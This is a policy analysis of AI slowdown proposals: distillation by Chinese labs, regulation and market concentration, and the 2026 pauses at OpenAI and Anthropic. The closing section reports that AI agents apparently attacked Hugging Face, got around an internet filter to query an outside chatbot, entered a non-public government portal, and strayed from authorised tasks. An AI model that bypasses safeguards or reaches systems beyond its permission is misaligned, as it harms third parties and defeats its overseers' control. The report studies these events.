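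The current American proposals put weaker limits on officials. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, an administration could prolong the pause by writing the new department's rules slowly. Amodei would allow stricter state laws, so the federal government wouldn't have the only say over safety, but a state couldn't release a model that a federal agency had blocked. The Banks-Schiff bill would also keep company notices secret, which would make favouritism harder to detect.

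Governments also use restricted models, and Forethought's warning about loyal AI applies most directly to this use. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to require that it obey the law rather than a particular official. Legislators and judges would need enough access to check compliance. Rules about when a company may release a model to the public would not provide any of these safeguards.

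### Employees who can resign or speak out

Employees have no formal control over unreleased models, but they know about them, and companies need their skills. Their influence has grown quickly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about half of them anonymous, signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signers asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that by July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at four companies had asked Washington for help with a slowdown.

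Some insiders have left instead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up shares that would have vested if he had stayed, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but doesn't show that he was right. Amodei published his call for pacing within days, but there is no public evidence that the resignation influenced him.

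Recruitment gives employees a less public kind of leverage. Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates just tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. Either way, employees have more influence when several companies are competing to hire them. A slowdown agreed by all the companies could weaken that influence, because a researcher who disliked the terms couldn't escape them by changing employers.

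Employees are not elected either, and a leak intended as a warning can expose trade secrets or help an attacker. The usual check is a protected channel to a regulator, who can verify a claim before the public hears it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide. Speaking out can still be expensive even where retaliation is illegal, since neither measure would have replaced the shares Coxon gave up.

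All of this leverage depends on companies needing people. A chief executive whose researchers threaten to resign has to listen if only they can build the next model, but may not have to if AI can do most of their work. Forethought makes the same point about soldiers in a coup. If companies had to wait before using new models for research, employees would remain harder to replace during the wait.

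## How far China's progress depends on American progress

Most predictions about China depend on how much its companies would lose if they had less American work to learn from. Researchers estimate this by comparing how far behind China is now with how far behind it would be if it had to work alone.

### How large the lead is

Epoch AI gives each model a single score for overall capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

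These figures are imprecise. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7. A DeepSeek model came within a point of that score the following May, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it in July. China was therefore five or seven months behind, depending on whether coming within a point counts as catching up. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point error changes the estimated lag by almost two months.

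scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the gap also fluctuates because companies release models only every few weeks or months. After a big American release, China can be many points behind but only a short time behind. Epoch AI found a similar pattern between open and closed models. Since January 2026, the best open models had lagged by an average of four months, but they trailed by 8 points, which the frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain.

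Government testers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence would also fit five or nine.

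These figures rely on public release dates, so they probably understate the lead by the two months that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased American models. Companies' own test results can also make China look closer than it is. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with the American models then on sale, but the model did worse in CAISI's private tests.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the method, the ratio compares leading laboratories and includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The institute converted the ratio to months based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. That leaves an American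 lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

Each doubling of compute is worth a little over 3 months of progress, so the 6.5 months recovered through distillation are equivalent to two doublings. 80,000 Hours therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The figure for distillation is the least certain, because the institute had few experiments to calibrate it against. One of the main sources was DeepSeek's work with its R1 model. In one DeepSeek experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised its score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is a large gain, but a small model has a lot to learn from a much better one, and maths answers are easy to check. A model already near the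 frontier might gain less.

The close match between the estimate and the measured gap is also a little suspicious, because if distillation accounts for the whole difference, China's own efficiency gains and every other kind of drafting add nothing. ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit from drafting is somewhat more than 6.5 months. But its own correction for unreleased models suggests a true lead of nine months, which would leave only four of the 13 months to explain.

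Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so his support is not fully independent.

### From months to a share of progress

In the formula for leads, d is the share of China's progress that depends on America's. Suppose distillation always closes half the distance between the level China could reach alone and the American frontier. Each month of American progress then adds half a month to China's level, so d is 0.5. If distillation had given China a single, permanent gain of 6.5 months, later American progress would not raise China's level, and d would be 0. Chinese companies distill each new American model, so d seems closer to 0.5 than to 0.

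d is the share of the gap that drafting closes. If China would be G months behind the United States on its own but is actually L months behind, d = (G − L)/G. The value of d depends heavily on the compute ratio used to calculate G. For example, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1.

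| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | What the ratio compares | Lead from compute alone | Implied d if the actual lead is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Leading laboratories, including rented chips (Institute for Progress) | 13 months | 0.5 |
| 9 | Whole countries (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 0.37 |
| 5.3 | Whole countries, high-end chips only (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 months | 0.17 |
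| 3.5 | One leading laboratory with another (Parrack) | 5.9 months | 0 |

National totals include many chips that never help train a frontier model, so the laboratories' own compute is probably a better guide to the quality of their best models. That favours the 16-to-1 ratio over Parrack's 9 to 1. But Parrack's figure for individual laboratories is much lower and would leave no gap to attribute to distillation. The result also depends on the method as much as the data, since the same 3.5-fold advantage implied a d of about 0.47 when the calculation treated it as a lasting difference in research speed instead of a fixed number of months.

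How much time a compute advantage is worth is also uncertain. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten assumes, a 16-fold advantage is worth 14 to 29 months, and d is between 0.55 and 0.78. The published estimates are therefore consistent with almost any value of d from 0 to about 0.8.

### Other ways of drafting

Chinese developers can get access to American work through papers, former employees and theft. They can also benefit just by waiting, because American companies find cheaper ways to train models, and specialised data and practice environments often cost much less a few months after the leading laboratories first buy them.

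Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower decide where to spend its effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

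The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own, other Chinese developers can freely distill from that model. Distillation also saves scarce Chinese compute, because the training examples are produced in American data centres.

China also relies on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. An American company that slowed its research would not take any of those chips away, so they shouldn't count towards d. A cap on research compute could even make more chips available to rent, unless export rules prevented it.

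### The scale of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). MiniMax sent about 13 million of these prompts and concentrated on coding.

In its September report, Anthropic described a much larger operation. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to people linked to Alibaba, with a peak of almost 3 million a day, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It also attributed over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Two days before the report came out, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies they accused of systematically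 mining American models since 2024.

These numbers are a better measure of effort than of benefit. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies in the February case had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed". Much distillation is routine work that several models could do, such as cleaning up existing data. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, called the campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain China's progress.

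Most of the detailed evidence also comes from Anthropic, which wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation. His point about the industry is fair, but it isn't a defense against the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts.

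Independent evidence shows that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But much of this work produces small, cheap models for factories, so it is weak evidence on whether China's best models depend on American ones.

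### Whether the new defences will last

American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% drop in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5–7% of its revenue for these measures, which suggests the company takes the threat seriously.

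Even a 99% drop might leave enough data to be useful. Five Chinese companies collected over 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. A 90% drop would leave over 18 million, more than in the February case, and a 99% drop would leave over 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Copying a frontier model takes far more data than that experiment did, but developers can choose their questions more carefully when each one is harder to ask. Anthropic's percentages also cover only the collection it detects.

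Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese customers can already buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives little protection in coding, because customers must receive the code, and a company trying to copy the model can run that code to check whether it works. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where Chinese companies have gained the most from following American ones. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

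If the defences work, they will make China less dependent on American progress. The American lead should then gradually grow, but a later slowdown would shrink it faster. With no drafting and a lead of 13 months, a year at half speed would shorten the lead by 6 months, to 7 months. With today's drafting and a lead of 6.5 months, the same slowdown would shorten it by only 3 months, but would leave a lead of 3.5 months. Blocking distillation therefore still helps a country that plans to slow down, if the blocking starts early enough for the lead to grow first.

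### What chip and cloud controls have done

For years, export controls had large gaps. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese front company, equivalent to roughly a million Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there.

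Better enforcement has had visible effects. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. More recently, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese companies. By November 2026, Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips, and data centres in the region had spare capacity, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on chip sales.

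Tom's Hardware estimated that China could fall up to nine months behind. At the time, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the index's method had recently changed in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, and the new defences against distillation had arrived at about the same time as the cloud rules, so nobody can yet separate the effects of these three changes.

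Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips anyway, which may matter more over five years than over one.

China's record of doing more with fewer chips is the best argument that it depends less on America than these figures suggest. AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in efficiency research, and gives the example of a DeepSeek method that reduces the memory a model needs. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, since those with more can run more experiments. American companies can also copy China's improvements, so DeepSeek's ideas may do little to narrow the gap.

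Heim offers another reason why chip shortages might not show up in a country's best models. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one flagship model. In April 2025 he predicted that China would match American models that year, but it did not do so on Epoch AI's index. His explanation still fits much of the evidence, including DeepSeek's early success, but shortages may affect flagship models more than he expected.

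### Limits on inputs

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI in two scenarios. In one, the United States restricts inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI for research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The lead formula supports this for a moderate slowdown. The table starts from a 7-month lead and uses three values of d. The low value fits the view that Chinese companies mostly make their own progress, the middle one comes from the Institute for Progress estimate, and the high one assumes drafting helps much more than distillation alone. The fourth column allows for a delay. AI Under Heaven notes that Chinese equivalents tend to follow American models by four to six months, so a slowdown might not affect China's drafting for about five months.

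| Dependence | d | Lead after a year at half speed | The same, if drafting slows only after 5 months | Lead after a year's complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 2.2 months | 1.7 months | China 2.6 months ahead |
| Middle | 0.5 | 4 months | about 2.8 months | 1 month |
| High | 0.75 | 5.5 months | about 3.6 months | 4 months |

At half speed, the United States stays ahead in every row. A complete stop is much riskier. With the same five-month delay, China would end up 1.5 months ahead even with middle dependence. In a slowdown of only a year, the delay removes much of the benefit of high dependence, because China would spend nearly half the year learning from models that American companies had built at full speed.

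If research speed scales with the square root of compute, a cap that halved research compute would slow research by less than half. With middle dependence and no delay, the US lead would fall only to about 5.2 months. The lead would also be about 5.2 months after a year at half speed if tighter chip controls cut China's independent progress to 80% of its usual pace.

The table leaves out compounding progress, so a waiting period that applied only to American companies could shrink the lead by more than the table shows.

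### Release delays

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies hold each model back longer for testing. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same and thinks it might even widen, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from.

If China benefited from American progress only through released models, delaying releases by an extra D months would eventually put China dD months further behind America's best internal models, where d measures China's dependence on American progress. With middle dependence (d = 0.5), a six-month delay would increase America's true lead from 7 months to 10. But the lead measured by released models would shrink to 4 months, because the released American models would be six months older while China would have fallen back by only three.

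| Dependence | True lead with an extra six-month delay | Lead by public releases |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 8.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Middle (0.5) | 10 months | 4 months |
| High (0.75) | 11.5 months | 5.5 months |

The public leads are identical to those after a year at half speed. A government that relied on public scores could not tell whether its lead was shrinking or only hidden, so it would need to know what companies had finished but not released.

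The true lead would grow less if Chinese companies learned mainly from papers, former employees or cheaper training data, since a release delay does not affect these. Theft of an unreleased model would eliminate the benefit. If American companies held their models back long enough, a Chinese model would become the best one on sale. This would take about 9 extra months with low dependence and 14 with middle dependence. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue well before then, though it would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

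### Measurements that would settle the matter

If the defences against distillation hold, Chinese companies that relied on Claude should fall further behind over the next year. Tighter chip controls could produce the same result, so comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative than measuring the national gap. ByteDance faces the same chip rules as its rivals, but its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. If Alibaba and Moonshot fell back while ByteDance did not, the likely cause would be the loss of distillation, though chip controls would be the better explanation if all three fell back equally.

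Models that American companies withhold provide another test of how much China depends on American progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners. If China matched restricted models as quickly as public ones, delaying releases would do little to slow it. Moonshot's strong result on one cyber test by November is some evidence of this, although the company could have learned from Anthropic's public models.

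A laboratory could also measure the value of distillation directly by training two models with the same compute, one of them on a stronger model's outputs, and comparing their scores. At the frontier's current pace, a difference of 7 points on Epoch AI's index would equal six months of progress. The models would have to be large enough to be close to the frontier, so the experiment would be expensive, but basing a national policy on the wrong value of d would do far more harm.

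To estimate the American lead more accurately, analysts would need to know when companies finished each model and how much compute they used for research. Companies now keep both private. Evaluators inside American companies could report this information to the US government without publishing it. For Chinese companies, the US government would have to rely on intelligence or on an agreement that let inspectors in.

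## Whether regulation concentrates an industry

David Sacks and other critics predict that AI rules would protect the leading developers from competition. Economists have tested similar predictions on earlier regulations, and whether they hold seems to depend on which companies a rule restrains. Some rules apply to every company in a market, and others only to companies above a certain size. A third kind, such as a cap on research speed, would mainly restrain whichever company is ahead. Most of the research concerns rules that apply to every company, while most of the AI proposals are of the other two kinds.

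### Europe's data-protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It covers companies of all sizes, including foreign companies that serve Europeans.

The clearest evidence of concentration comes from the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, connecting through France so that sites would treat them as European visitors. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per website had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

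Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so four equal companies score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. For all website suppliers together, this index rose by 17% in a week, from 146 to 171. For advertising suppliers it rose by 25%. When a website that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly.

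Large suppliers may have had better products, or websites may have trusted them more to obey the law. Users' choices don't seem to explain the shift, because concentration rose about as much on websites without a consent or cookie notice as on those with one. A similar preference for large suppliers could affect AI even if the law exempted small developers. A hospital that feared being sued over a model's mistakes might choose Anthropic or OpenAI over a small company because that choice would be easier to defend.

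By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers websites used and the overall concentration index had returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. One possible reason for the return is weak enforcement, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, so they might have used even more by December without it. Johnson and colleagues scanned the websites only once before the deadline and had no unaffected group to compare them with. Their result for the first week is much more reliable, because about three-quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline.

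A larger study, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern. It followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months after, so it could adjust for existing trends. Google lost some business, but its competitors lost more, so its market share rose about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Google gained most in analytics, where its share rose 1.4 points from 39%, and lost share in video.

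In this study, the concentration index rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, compared with 25 points, or 17%, in the study by Johnson and colleagues. The percentages differ more than the points because Peukert and colleagues counted all of Google's services as one company, so their index started at 951 rather than 146. The market definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but neither result suggests that the GDPR transformed the industry.

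Peukert and colleagues are also careful about attributing the changes to the GDPR. Websites outside Europe with no European audience changed too, so they can't serve as a comparison group. Piracy websites, whose operators have little reason to obey privacy law, showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the GDPR was responsible.

The largest reported effect is on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, because some of the missing apps would have become popular.

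At about the same time, however, Google was removing apps that broke its privacy rules, and in December 2017 it announced minimum technical standards that many old apps did not meet. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR took effect. Google's cleanup may therefore have caused much of the sudden exit from its store. Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exit, but they do not discuss the new technical standards. They also found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. The GDPR could explain this, but so could Google's removal of apps that broke its privacy rules.

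The drop in new apps is better evidence, since new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said the new requirements and costs had led them not to launch an app they had already developed. But the study only counts apps, so it can't show whether the industry became more concentrated, with large developers taking over the users that small ones lost.

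### Drug approval after 1962

American drug companies could not ignore their regulator as easily as websites could. Since 1938, they had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

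Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds sold as drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug law from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, which together explained most of the variation before the law. His estimate was about 41 a year, so he concluded that the law had caused the entire drop. He put its net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drugs.

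The estimate rests on only 15 years of data, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Grabowski considers another objection in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, that drug researchers might have been running out of promising ideas. Britain is a useful comparison because scientists there had much the same ideas to work with. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This supports Peltzman, but he counted drugs, not companies, so his result can't show whether the industry became more concentrated.

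Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American companies of different sizes, measured by their research spending, and used British trends to separate the FDA's effect from other changes. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost little productivity and gained more from weaker competition than they lost. This is the best evidence for the critics' view, and an example of a company profiting when a rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own.

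Many British companies also sold drugs in the United States and had to satisfy the FDA, so the comparison with Britain may understate the law's effect on small American companies.

Relaxing a rule can make an industry less concentrated. The FDA has moved some types of medical device from its strictest regulatory class to a moderate one. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared these types with others whose rules had not changed. It found that innovation increased, especially among small and inexperienced companies, and that patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% relative to the comparison groups. The FDA presumably relaxed the rules for devices it already considered fairly safe, so the result may not apply to a technology whose risks are poorly understood.

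The drug and device studies are relevant to any AI law that requires approval before release. Approval is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies more. But the FDA requires every drug company to get approval, whereas Amodei wants to regulate only frontier developers. The American drug industry would be a good guide to his plan only if the plan's rules later spread to smaller companies.

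The contrast between drugs and websites also suggests that enforcement matters. New drugs were still scarce in 1970, eight years after the law passed, because no company could sell one without permission. Most of the GDPR's effect on website suppliers disappeared within seven months, while regulators were issuing warnings but no fines. On this evidence, a voluntary agreement like the White House accord would probably do little to concentrate the AI industry.

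### Rules that start at a size threshold

An exemption protects small companies, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. In France, many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. A company that reaches this size has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs.

Suppose these duties cost a company €30,000 a year, and each extra employee would add €5,000 a year to its profit before that cost. A company that would otherwise employ 53 people would gain €20,000 by growing from 49 but pay €30,000 to comply, so it stays at 49. A company that would otherwise employ 60 would gain €55,000, so it grows anyway. As a result, companies cluster just below the threshold, leaving fewer just above it.

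Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found this pattern in records of French companies from 1995 to 2007. American companies show no similar break at 50 employees, which makes the French rules the likely cause. The economists estimated that the rules cost companies above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP, though that figure depends heavily on how easily French wages can fall. In their model, small companies gain, because they avoid the rules and pay slightly lower wages, while large companies and workers lose.

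The study's results are uncertain because it uses a model to estimate the size companies would have reached without the rules, and because some companies may have reported 49 employees while employing more. It also measures the size of companies rather than their share of any market.

The French rules apply to large companies but not small ones, so the results don't support the simple claim that regulation protects the largest companies. But an industry leader could benefit if a promising challenger stopped growing at 49 employees to stay exempt. French companies just below the threshold also seem to innovate less than their size would suggest, probably because a successful invention would push them over it.

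### Which developers current AI laws bind

The main AI safety laws also use thresholds, but base them on compute and revenue instead of number of employees. California's SB 53 calls a company a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the company and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious incidents. New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same two thresholds, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

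The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

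The table applies these thresholds to six imaginary developers. It assumes that each offers its models in all three places.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Heaviest duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading frontier developer | 10^27 | $40 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Large technology company with a small AI business | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
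| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | No | Yes |
| Mid-sized developer | 3 × 10^25 | $600 million | No | Yes |
| Small developer of open models | 10^24 | $5 million | No | No |
| Company that builds products on other developers' models | None | $10 billion | No | No |

The American state laws put their heaviest duties only on companies that have high revenue and are close to the frontier, so it is hard to argue that they keep small companies out. They are more open to the criticism that they demand too little of some newcomers, since a company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could build a very capable model and face only the lighter duties. Anthropic's June framework would close part of this gap by also covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

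The EU law covers much smaller models. Its threshold is about 1% of the compute used to train today's best models, compared with 10% for the state laws. The mid-sized developer in the table would have the same kind of duties as the leader but only a small fraction of the leader's revenue. If any of these laws concentrates the industry, the EU's seems the most likely to. It could also cover Chinese laboratories that the state laws miss, because a laboratory that was short of chips but unusually efficient might train a strong model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

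AI companies have less reason to stop at a revenue threshold than French companies have to stop at 49 employees. Suppose crossing $500 million costs a developer $25 million a year, the figure Scott Alexander used for safety testing, and the developer keeps half of any extra revenue as profit. It would be better off staying below the threshold unless it could reach $550 million. A company whose revenue doubled every year would get from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it would have little reason to slow down. A company growing by 5% a year would take almost two years and might well hesitate.

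Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer can plan a training run to end just short of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, however. With better algorithms, a developer would give up less capability by staying below the threshold. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model trained just below the threshold in three years would be as capable as one that takes almost 8 × 10^26 FLOP today. Cheaper chips would also let more companies afford runs above the threshold. A fixed threshold could therefore miss some dangerous models and eventually cover companies well behind the frontier.

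None of these laws has been in force long enough to measure its effect on competition. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and European regulators could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models only from August. The French evidence is useful in the meantime, but it covers thousands of companies in many separate markets. AI has only a few companies near the thresholds, and one merger or failed model could change the market more than any of these laws.

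### Caps on the leader's speed

Economists have almost no speed caps to study, because governments rarely tell a leading company to improve its products more slowly. Antitrust law restricts leaders in other ways. In 1956, the telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free and to stay out of most other businesses. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that innovation based on those patents increased, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, AT&T could still shut out competitors.

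The comparison with AI is loose. AT&T had to share its inventions but could continue its research as fast as before, whereas a cap on research compute would slow a developer's research without making it share anything. But the telephone industry shows that helping other companies innovate may not be enough if the leader controls access to customers. AI developers that caught up during a slowdown could face this problem if the leader had far more compute to serve customers.

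The studies of drug approval and of websites under the GDPR are little help here, because they measure the cost of complying with a rule. A large company can pay that cost more easily than a small one, but it can't avoid an effective speed cap by spending more. Whether followers gained from the cap would depend on how much they relied on the leader's progress, which those studies can't show.

The effects of a cap could be easier to study if it applied only above a compute threshold. Economists could then compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect, much as Rogers compared medical devices. But they would need data on unreleased models and research compute, which companies keep private. They would also have very few companies to compare, and the cap would probably slow those below the threshold too, since they learn from the companies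 above it.

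## Who moved ahead during the slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their own work in the second half of 2026, although no law required it. These slowdowns are the closest thing to direct evidence of who gains when AI development slows. Google improved its position most over the same months. It appeared to be behind in August and ranked first on one index in October. It is much harder to show that Google gained because its rivals had slowed down.

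### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's interruptions began with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, the company concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. On 7 August, it announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. Reuters reported that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls.

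On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run restarted, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Parrack lists other incidents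 from the same period, including one in which agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI gave no date for resuming. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

### What Anthropic stopped

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for training models) for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so customers probably noticed little.

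The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November go further. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. It also began the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the training that shapes its models' values.

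| Announced | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Astra work that met them |
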